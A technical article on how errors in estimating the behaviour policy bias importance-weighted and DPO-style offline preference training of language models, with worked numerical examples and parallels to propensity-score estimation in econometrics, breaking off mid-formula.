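# Bias from estimated behaviour policies in offline language model alignment

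## Preference data, the policy that produced it, and importance weights

Offline alignment trains a language model on a fixed collection of responses that have already been generated and judged. Researchers call the process that generated them the behaviour policy, whether it was one model, a pool of models, or people. The behaviour policy produced some responses often and others rarely, so an average over the collection describes that policy, but the developer wants to know about the model being trained. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the behaviour policy. For most public datasets, nobody recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities, so a stand-in model has to estimate them, and any error in its estimates carries over into the weighted average.

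Medical statisticians and economists faced this problem before language models existed. They often study treatments that nobody assigned at random, so they need the probability that a person with given characteristics received the treatment. They call this probability the propensity score and usually have to estimate it. Companies that log which advertisement each visitor saw face the same task when the logging system is too complex to reconstruct.

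### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a user's prompt, x, it returns a response, y. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the response is the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Every language model is therefore a policy, and so is a team of human writers, though nobody can write down the team's probabilities.

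After first training a language model on a very large body of text, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. Preference training starts from the resulting model. Developers can also use SFT on the responses in somebody else's dataset to produce a model that imitates whoever wrote them.

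Preference training uses preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a judge preferred. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) breaks the standard account of such data into three random steps. A prompt comes from a distribution of prompts, a policy generates two responses to it independently, and the judge picks the first response with a probability that depends on the prompt and both responses.

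Most methods take that last probability from the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the preference probability is the logistic function of the reward difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred with probability 50%, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability of about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, and adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preferences. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, but Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, cite evidence that human preferences often are not.

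Training of this kind is offline when the data stay fixed. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as collecting a dataset once and then optimising a policy on it, much as one trains a classifier. Online training samples fresh responses from the current model after every update and needs a judge or reward model to score them. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute. Lambert reports that it tends to perform slightly worse than online reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use it extensively. Its weakness is that the responses stay fixed while the model changes during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the resulting mismatch, in which the policy learns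 from one distribution of responses but generates from its own once deployed.

### Three policies under one symbol

The target policy, π, is the model being trained. An offline run also involves three other distributions, and papers often call all three π_ref.

The behaviour policy μ is whatever actually generated the responses. It is a fact about the past. The estimated behaviour policy μ̂ is a model that stands in for μ when a formula calls for probabilities. The reference model π_ref is the fixed model from which training penalises departures. In the usual objective the developer maximises

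average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

A developer may anchor training to any reference model. A poor choice may give a poor result, but no reference model is the true one. An estimate of μ can be wrong because μ is the policy that actually produced the data.

Using π_ref for both the policy that generated the responses and the anchor does no harm in the simplest pipeline, where a developer samples both responses from an SFT model and then trains that same model with its starting point as the anchor. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) outline direct preference optimization (DPO) this way, as a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Kim and colleagues likewise write that the pair comes from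 π_ref, usually an SFT model. But Rafailov and colleagues note that people would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate new ones, and that the true reference distribution for those datasets may be unavailable.

Suppose a developer trains a small open model on responses written by GPT-4o. The small model's own SFT version may be an excellent anchor, because the developer wants to keep its abilities. But if the developer also uses it to estimate how likely GPT-4o was to write a long response, the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, because small errors in the token probabilities multiply. For example, understating every token's probability by 1% understates the probability of a 300-token response by a factor of about 20.

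### Why nobody knows the behaviour policy

Xu and colleagues name two common reasons: the responses may come from a different language model, or from a heterogeneous set of models. Public datasets supply plenty of both. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a collection of 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions, with scores from OpenAI's GPT-4. For each instruction its builders drew four models at random from a pool of 17, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). If every model in the pool was equally likely, the behaviour policy is a mixture,

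μ(y | x) = (1/17) × [p₁(y | x) + … + p₁₇(y | x)],

and anyone holding all 17 models could compute it by scoring each response 17 times. In practice that is seldom possible. The list of outside models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family, runs from Falcon 7B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so an outsider cannot compute the probability it gives to an arbitrary text.

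In some recent preference data, the two responses come from different policies rather than being independent draws from one. Lambert describes the preference data of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which the preferred response comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that this pairing covers half of Olmo 3's preference data and that a language model judged the other half. Where the source of a response determines its label, the preferred and rejected responses have different behaviour policies, so no single μ̂ can be right for both.

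Practitioners have changed their minds about whether the source of the responses matters for training. Lambert recounts that work around Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, found it important to include some responses from the model being trained, whereas the 2025 releases followed a theory called Delta Learning, which holds that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than their source. This may well be sound advice for choosing data, but it doesn't help a method whose formula contains μ.

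A developer who has the right model may still not know its sampling settings. Generation software rarely draws from the model's raw probabilities. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range when developers sample responses for training. If three possible next tokens have raw probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the third to about 0.055, so an analyst who assumed temperature 1 would be wrong by nearly a factor of two on a single token. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total, so the third token would never appear with top-p at 0.9.

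### The importance-weighting identity

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The quantity of interest is the value of the target policy, its average reward:

V = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The data come from μ. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) gives

V = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) / μ(y)] × r(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from μ, each with its reward multiplied by the importance weight w(y) = π(y)/μ(y). An analyst with n logged responses therefore averages w(y)r(y) over them. The same derivation holds if r is a preference label or a training loss instead of a reward.

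The division requires μ to give positive probability to every response that π can produce, a condition called overlap. If top-p sampling excluded a response from the data, no weighting can make up for its absence. For the overlap to be useful, μ(y) must also not be too small, because a response with a tiny μ(y) gets a very large weight the few times it appears.

Four terms describe how well such an estimate works. Its bias is the difference between its average over many hypothetical datasets and the truth. Its variance measures how much it scatters from one dataset to the next. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow. With the true μ in the denominator the weighted average is unbiased and consistent, and its variance is

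(1/n) × [Σ π(y)² r(y)² / μ(y) − V²].

A small μ(y) under a large π(y) drives this up, and for that reason practitioners often cap the largest weights.

### The error from a wrong denominator

Now put μ̂ in the denominator. The responses still come from μ, so the weighted average tends to Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ̂(y)] × r(y). Subtracting V leaves

bias = Σ π(y) × (μ(y)/μ̂(y) − 1) × r(y).

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive the same expression for policies that choose web content or advertisements. The expression holds when μ̂ does not depend on the responses in the average. To ensure this, they suggest fitting μ̂ on one part of the dataset and computing the estimate on the other. A μ̂ fitted to the same responses varies with them, and its errors can partly cancel the sampling noise.

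The outer factor is the target policy's probability, so an error on a response that μ almost never produced still gets a large weight if π favours that response. The bracket contains a ratio, so overestimating and underestimating μ(y) have unequal effects. With positive rewards, a μ̂(y) that is too large can at most remove that response's contribution to V, whereas one that is too small can inflate it without limit. The expression does not depend on n, so more data reduce the variance but do not change the bias.

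The sampling error in the estimated behaviour policy μ̂ shrinks as the fitting data grow. But if the model is misspecified, it cannot equal the true behaviour policy μ however much data it is fitted to. An example is a single SFT model of ordinary size fitted to the output of 17 different models.

### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The behaviour policy produces them with probabilities μ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the estimated behaviour policy is μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The target policy, π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), puts most of its probability on C, which was rare in the data. The rewards are r = (0, 0.5, 1).

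| Response | Correct weight π/μ | Weight used π/μ̂ | Contribution to true value | Contribution to estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.089 | −0.011 |
| C | 6.00 | 12.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | 1.29 | +0.59 |

The true value is 0.70, but the weighted estimate tends to 1.29, which no policy could achieve because no reward exceeds 1. The plain average of the logged rewards is 0.30. In this case, weighting with the wrong denominator gives a larger error (0.59) than not weighting at all (0.40).

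Nearly all the error comes from C. The estimate μ̂ is off by 0.05 on both B and C, but 0.05 is one ninth of the estimated probability of B and equal to the estimated probability of C. The mismatch barely changes ordinary measures of fit. The SFT objective is the average log-probability a model assigns to the data, and by that measure μ̂ is only 0.022 per response below the true μ.

With 1,000 logged responses, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11 and a bias of 0.59. The bias already exceeds the standard deviation at around 40 responses.

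The weighted estimate converges to Σ π(y) × [r(y)μ(y)/μ̂(y)], so in training an optimiser behaves as if each response had the reward in the square brackets. For A, B and C, those rewards are 0, 0.44 and 2. C has the highest true reward, so the optimiser would be right to favour it. But if C's true reward were 0.3, the optimiser would treat it as 0.6 and wrongly favour C over B, whose true reward is 0.5.

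### What the sum of the weights reveals

The correct weights average to 1 over data from μ, because Σ μ(y) × π(y)/μ(y) = Σ π(y) = 1. In the example, the weights in use average to 0.20 + 0.18 + 1.20 = 1.58. The analyst can compute this average without knowing μ or any reward, and with 1,000 responses it would lie about five standard errors from 1. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) builds a formal test on this fact. One version of the test uses a target policy that always picks the same action. Applied to A, B and C in turn, it gives averages of 1, 0.89 and 2, which identifies C as the main source of the error. With real text, this version has little data for each response, because a long response seldom occurs twice.

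Because the average weight is 1.58 rather than 1, the bias also depends on where the reward's zero lies. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no Bradley-Terry preference, but it changes the true value to −0.30 and the limit of the estimate to −0.29. The bias drops from 0.59 to 0.01 only because the badly weighted response now has a reward of zero. Doubly robust estimators use this systematically by subtracting a predicted reward before weighting. A cruder fix is to divide the estimate by the average weight. With the original rewards, this gives 0.82, which is much closer than 1.29 to the true value of 0.70 but still too high.

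The check can pass even when the weights are wrong. If π equals μ̂, every weight is 1 whatever μ was. Preference training often starts this way, with the target policy, the reference model and the stand-in all copies of one SFT model. London and Joachims also warn that the check can fail when the recorded probabilities are correct, because a flexible policy trained to maximise the weighted estimate can memorise the logged actions that earned good rewards, which pushes the average weight far above 1.

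Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the check also fails when μ̂ omits something that influenced both the choice of action and the reward. In their example, one item has a reward of 1 for one group of users and 0 for the other, while a second item has a reward of 0.7 for everyone. If the groups are equal in size, always showing the first item is worth 0.5 and always showing the second is worth 0.7. Suppose the logging system shows each user the better item nine times in ten. An analyst who cannot see the groups estimates each item's probability by its overall frequency, one half, and so values the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.7. This ranks the wrong item first, and the check does not detect the error because the average weight is exactly 1 for both items. A preference dataset that lacks the earlier turns of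 its conversations, or the developer's hidden instructions to the model, could lead to the same error.

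## DPO with a reference model fitted to the preferred responses

DPO trains a model on preference pairs without computing importance weights, so a wrong estimate of the behaviour policy μ cannot inflate a weight. Its loss does contain a reference model, though, and when the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting the reference model to the preferred responses only. This gives a different distribution from μ, however much data there is. The harm depends on whether the developer needs the reference model to stand in for μ or to limit how far training moves the model.

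### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

Written out for a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling gives a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Solving this for r(y) and substituting into J gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises J. A smaller β moves π* further from the reference model towards high rewards.

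Nobody can use this formula directly on text, because Z sums over every possible response. Estimating Z by sampling doesn't help much. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

DPO gets rid of Z by working with pairs. Rearranged, the formula for π* becomes r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. The term β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model being trained in place of π* and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

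loss = −average of log σ(m(y_w) − m(y_l)), with m(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected response, and m is the implicit reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, by an amount proportional to σ(m(y_l) − m(y_w)). If training starts from the reference model, this factor is initially one half for every pair, and it shrinks as the model comes to favour y_w over y_l more strongly than the reference model does. The reference model affects training only through this factor.

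### Fitting the reference model to the winners

Rafailov and colleagues fit the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. They say this reduces the shift between the true reference distribution and the π_ref that DPO uses, so they treat π_ref as an estimate of μ.

Rafailov et al. applied this method to an Anthropic dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, whose responses came from an unidentified large language model. Their reference model was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the preferred responses. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO with this reference model was the only computationally efficient method they tried that improved on the dataset's own preferred responses. They did not compare it with DPO using another reference model, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of fitting the reference model to the preferred responses. In their summarisation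 experiment, the reference model also differed from the model that generated the response pairs, which was another SFT model trained in a similar way.

Suppose that μ generates the two responses independently. A response y ends up as the winner if it comes first and beats the second response, or comes second and beats the first. The winners therefore have the distribution

2μ(y) × Σ μ(y′) P(y preferred to y′).

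The sum is y's win rate, the chance that y beats a fresh draw from μ. Responses with a win rate above 50% are more common among the winners than in μ, and those below 50% are less common.

In the three-response example, μ is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. With Bradley-Terry preferences the win rates are 0.428, 0.549 and 0.665, so the winners have the distribution (0.428, 0.439, 0.133). An SFT model trained on unlimited winners converges to this distribution. The losers have the distribution (0.572, 0.361, 0.067), and the average of the winner and loser distributions is exactly μ. A developer who wants to estimate μ should therefore fine-tune on both responses in each pair, which also doubles the amount of training text.

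This remedy requires pairs of responses sampled from μ without any selection. Many dataset builders generate several responses to a prompt and keep only the best and the worst. A model fitted to both would give too little probability to middling responses.

Fitting the reference model to the preferred responses can at most double a response's probability, because a win rate cannot exceed 1. It can also reduce the probability to zero, because a response that always loses never appears among the preferred responses. If the analyst uses the distribution of preferred responses as the denominator of an importance weight, good responses get weights that are too small. For the target policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) in the example, the weighted estimate tends to 0.54, while the true value is 0.70.

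### When the behaviour policy drops out

DPO never divides by μ. With unlimited data, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) write in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, its loss becomes

−Σ μ(y) μ(y′) P(y preferred to y′) log σ(m(y) − m(y′)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The behaviour policy only sets how much each pair counts. A pair's contribution is smallest when σ(m(y) − m(y′)) equals the true preference probability. If Bradley-Terry holds, setting m equal to the true reward plus a constant achieves this for every pair at once, and then it makes no difference how much each pair counts.

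DPO's optimum is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z for any μ, provided that Bradley-Terry holds, the model class contains this policy, and μ gives positive probability to every response that π_ref can produce. Under these conditions, a developer doesn't need to know μ. μ affects only precision, since a finite dataset contains few comparisons involving responses that are rare under μ.

### What a different anchor changes

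The reference model still matters under these conditions, because it appears in the optimum. Replacing π_ref by another model π̃ has the same effect as keeping π_ref and adding

β log[π̃(y)/π_ref(y)]

to the reward of each response. In the example with β = 0.5, a developer who intends to anchor on μ could end up with any of these policies:

| Anchor | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
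| μ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.55 |
| μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.239 | 0.585 | 0.177 | 0.47 |
| Winners (0.428, 0.439, 0.133) | 0.164 | 0.459 | 0.377 | 0.61 |

Anchoring on μ̂ cuts the probability of the best response, C, from 0.318 to 0.177. μ̂ gives C half its true probability, which has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 × log 2 ≈ 0.35 from its reward of 1. The same underestimate had the opposite effect in importance weighting, where it doubled C's apparent reward.

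The anchor fitted to the winners gives a higher average reward than μ does. It already puts more weight on good responses, so DPO shifts towards them a second time, as if the reward gap between A and C were 1.22 instead of 1. This is an error if the developer wants a fixed trade-off between reward and distance from μ, because the policy ends up further from μ than intended. A developer who just wants a good model may be happy with it. A published bound for DPO grows with the error in the reference model, which makes sense only if the target is the policy anchored on the true μ.

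DPO multiplies the logarithm of the anchor's error by β. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put β at 0.03 to 0.1 in much current practice. With β = 0.05, the factor-of-20 error from the earlier 300-token example lowers the response's reward by only 0.15, about the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of being preferred. Importance-weighted versions of DPO lose this protection because they divide by an estimate of μ, so their weights would be wrong by the full factor of 20.

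### How the behaviour policy comes back in

All three conditions are doubtful for language models. These models share parameters across prompts and responses, so they cannot set every probability separately. Suppose that in the example the model can only multiply the probabilities of B and C by a common factor. DPO then has to give B and C the same reward, between 0.5 and 1. That reward depends on how often each was compared with A. It is 0.59 when the behaviour policy μ is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and 0.89 when μ is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the anchor stays at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and β at 0.5, so that only the source of the pairs differs, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.234 in the first case and 0.144 in the second.

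The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum then corresponds to the reward function that best fits the preferences on average over pairs from μ, provided a best fit exists. The choice of μ can reverse a ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If μ produces the three equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If μ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), most comparisons involve A, and the fitted rewards are 0 for A, −1.36 for B and 1.36 for C. If B is the common response instead, A has the highest reward and C the lowest. In this example, when one response is much more common than the others, DPO gives the highest reward to the response that usually beats it.

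In some datasets the source of a response decides the label, as with the Qwen 3 pairs in Olmo 3's preference data. Pan, Cai and colleagues analyse this case, with winners drawn from one distribution, π_w, and losers independently from another, π_l. DPO's optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y) × [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β).

Given two texts y and y′, the odds that y was the winner are π_w(y)π_l(y′) to π_w(y′)π_l(y). This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)], so the reward that DPO learns depends only on the behaviour policies. If β is 1 and the losers come from the reference model, the optimum is π_w, so DPO learns to copy the source of the winners.

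The formula is only approximate for pairs that a judge labels after μ has generated them, because the winner and the loser are then not independent. In the three-response example, it implies a reward gap of 0.97 between A and C when the true gap is 1. The approximation gets worse as preferences get stronger. With rewards five times as large, the formula implies a gap of 3.3 instead of 5.

When the preference data doesn't cover every response, the loss doesn't determine a unique optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where π_ref is uniform but μ produces only the first two, with equal probability. Their own loss, like DPO's, then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses. Any policy with the right ratio is optimal, whether it gives the third response a probability of 1% or 99%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference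 Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes having too few constraints in this way as "almost always the case", and concludes that the KL penalty then fails to keep the policy near the reference model.

Which of these optima training reaches depends on the optimiser. Pan, Cai and colleagues state a theorem that gradient descent on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that the data cannot contain. In a model with one adjustable score per response, this holds exactly for the score but only approximately for the probability, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the two observed responses have rewards of 0 and 0.5, β is 0.5 and training starts from the uniform reference. The probability of the unseen response then falls from 0.333 to 0.307. If its true reward is 1, the KL-penalised optimum would give it 0.665. In real language models, shared parameters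 make the outcome harder to predict. Matrenok and colleagues point out that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair and shifts the lost probability to text outside the data.

DPO can overfit a finite dataset even when μ covers every response. Most pairs have a single label, so the recorded preference is 0% or 100%, and a Bradley-Terry model can match that only with an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small three-response policy on one comparison of each pair, in which one response won both of its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that response at every value of β they tried. They also show that the probability of a response with no recorded win goes to zero. A response that μ seldom produced has had few chances to win, so its probability can collapse because of the behaviour policy rather than its quality. Developers limit this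 by stopping training early.

### IPO keeps the two policies apart

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO), and their notation separates the policies that DPO's merges. Responses come from μ, and the penalty refers to π_ref. (The distinction is easy to lose: at one point they call μ "the reference policy" themselves.) IPO maximises

the probability that a response from π beats one from μ, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

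IPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp((win rate of y against μ) / β). The behaviour policy μ is part of the objective, as the opponent to beat, even if Bradley-Terry holds and coverage is complete. In the circular example with μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the win rates of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.22 and 0.78, so IPO favours C, as DPO did. Unlike DPO's objective, IPO's explicitly rewards beating the policy that generated the data.

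IPO doesn't require anyone to calculate μ(y), because the pairs in the dataset already supply the opponents. Its loss for each pair is the squared difference between

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] and 1/(2β).

IPO's target is finite, so a unanimous preference no longer drives the rejected response's probability to zero. With two responses, uniform μ and π_ref, and one response always preferred, DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at any β. IPO gives it 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

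The proof that this loss matches the objective assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same μ. That assumption fails when a strong model wrote the winner and a weak one wrote the loser, so IPO's target for such data is no longer the stated objective. Replacing the reference model π_ref has the same effect as in DPO, because π_ref is a factor in the optimal policy for both methods.

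### Experiments that change the reference model

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran an early test of how the choice of reference model affects DPO. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, first with each model's own SFT version as the reference and then with two stronger models. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Each score is the best across several values of β.

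| Model trained | Before DPO | Reference: its own SFT version | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Reference: Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped only when combined with certain trained models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained, since Mistral 7B did best with a reference that shared its base model, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama model as the reference.

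The preference pairs stayed the same, so this experiment tests the choice of reference model, not the policy that generated the responses. Much of the gain may come from copying the reference model. With β = 10, a reward difference of 1 changes the odds between two responses by only about 10% at DPO's optimum, yet Mistral 7B still scored 18.74 with Mistral-Instruct as its reference, compared with 20.55 for Mistral-Instruct itself.

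In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) obtain a new reference model without using outside models. They train a model by DPO or by SimPO, a method with no reference model, then train the starting model again on the same pairs, using the result of the first run as the reference. Across four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, this raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average. The extra computation does not explain the gain, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 36.3 after ordinary DPO, 35.2 after twice as much DPO, and 39.3 with the new reference. However, the researchers retuned β and the learning rate for each method, so the reference model was not the only thing that changed.

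*Pre-DPO* is more informative about the two roles than the 2024 experiment, because the sampler is known in half of its runs. For the two Instruct models, Pan, Shen and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt from the starting model and paired the best with the worst. In ordinary DPO on these pairs, the reference model is the sampler, apart from the temperature and top-p settings. Scores went up with the new reference, even though it is further from the sampler. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that π_ref should estimate μ as well as possible, but would be expected if π_ref serves mainly as an anchor.

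Testing the sampler's effect requires changing the responses while keeping the reference model fixed, as Pan, Cai and colleagues did. They started every run from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, used UltraFeedback prompts, and had a reward model sort the available responses to each prompt into five quality levels. When the rejected response was the worst one, replacing a low-quality preferred response with the best one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred response was the best one, changing the rejected response kept the score between 33.6 and 36.5. In another test, making 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected responses sampled from the model itself, raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4.

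If the three conditions held and data were unlimited, none of these changes would have affected the result. The choice of responses clearly matters in practice, but these experiments cannot establish whether the cause is a limited model class, poor coverage or too little data. The quality of the responses also changed along with their source, and the reward model's ranking determined every label.

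The evidence closest to Rafailov and colleagues' recipe concerns its first step, fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on the preferred responses from each of two datasets and scored them on AlpacaEval 2 before any preference training. After fine-tuning on Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model than either, Llama's score rose from 18.1 to 23.0, while Mistral's fell from 27.6 to 25.3. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, whose responses are worse than the models' own, Llama's score fell from 18.1 to 9.8 and Mistral's from 27.2 to 13.4.

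A model that imitates weak responses may estimate μ better than the model it replaced, but it is a worse starting point for training and probably a worse model to keep the policy close to. A developer can avoid this conflict by fitting a separate model to both responses, using it wherever a formula contains μ, and keeping the original SFT model as the reference. None of these experiments compares a reference model fitted to the preferred responses with one fitted to both responses on the same pairs, so the practical effect of the recipe's bias is still unmeasured.

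## Treatment effects in econometrics: why an estimated propensity score can beat the true one

Statisticians and economists have shown that, for some problems, dividing by an estimated probability gives a more accurate answer than dividing by the true one. The simplest case is a single decision, such as whether a person receives a treatment. The analyst has to fit the estimate to the same data, with a model that can represent the true probabilities. A language model fitted to somebody else's responses to estimate μ often can't represent them.

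### Average treatment effects and inverse-propensity weighting

Suppose some unemployed people take a training course, and an economist wants to know its effect on earnings. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the course and Y(0) without it, and the economist observes only one of them. The average treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone. Comparing the average earnings of people who took the course with those of people who didn't can mislead, because the people who took it may have been younger or better educated to begin with.

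Inverse-propensity weighting adjusts for such differences. Let T be 1 for people who took the course and 0 for the rest, let X stand for a person's recorded characteristics, and let p(X) be the propensity score. The estimate is the average over all n people of

TY/p(X) − (1 − T)Y/(1 − p(X)).

A person who had a 20% chance of taking the course and took it gets a weight of 5, and so also represents four similar people who didn't take it. This works only under unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same X, taking the course is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It also requires overlap, which here means that p(X) is strictly between 0 and 1.

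The first term, TY/p(X), is an importance-weighted outcome for a target policy that sends everybody on the course, with the propensity score in place of μ. Its average estimates the mean of Y(1). The other term does the same for Y(0), so the examples below use only the first.

### Six heads in ten tosses

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether each of ten people gets a treatment, so the true propensity score p is 0.5. Six people get it. All ten would have an outcome of 1 if treated, so the true mean of Y(1) is 1. With the true p, each treated person has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimate is 6 × 2 / 10 = 1.2. If the experimenter replaces p with the observed share treated, 0.6, each weight is 1/0.6 and the estimate is 6 × (1/0.6) / 10 = 1.0, which equals the true mean.

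With the true p, the weights average 1.2. The excess over 1 is due to chance because the denominator is correct, though an average far from 1 can indicate a wrong denominator in other cases. Over many repetitions, the estimate with the true score averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The estimate with the observed share is exactly 1 every time, unless nobody gets the treatment, which happens on average once in 1,024 experiments.

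Dividing by the average weight would also have fixed this example, but it doesn't always work. Suppose there are ten young and ten old people, the coin is still fair, and the outcome under treatment is 1 for the young and 0 for the old. The true mean is 0.5. By chance, six of the young and four of the old get the treatment. Weighting by the true score gives an estimate of 6 × 2 / 20 = 0.6. The average weight is exactly 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Estimating a separate score for each age group gives 0.6 for the young and 0.4 for the old, and the estimate becomes 6 × (1/0.6) / 20 = 0.5. Including age in the propensity model removes the error even though age had no influence on who got the treatment.

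*On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (Herren and Hahn, 2023) shows why this happens whenever X takes a limited number of values. Weighting by the true score multiplies the average outcome of the treated people in each group by p̂/p, the observed share treated divided by the expected share. In the example, that factor is 1.2 for the young and 0.8 for the old. Weighting by the estimated score puts the observed share in the denominator as well, so the factor is always 1.

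### The term that cancels chance imbalance

With continuous characteristics such as income, no two people may have the same X, so we can't estimate p from the share of people treated at each value of X. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved that the estimated score still has an advantage in this case. They estimate p by logistic regression on powers and products of the characteristics, adding more terms as the sample grows. Weighting by this estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance a well-behaved estimator can have without assuming a particular form for the outcomes. Weighting by the true score generally doesn't reach it.

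The expanded proof in *Addendum to "Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects"* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2002) shows that in large samples the estimate of the mean of Y(1) behaves like the average of

TY/p − E(Y|X)(T − p)/p,

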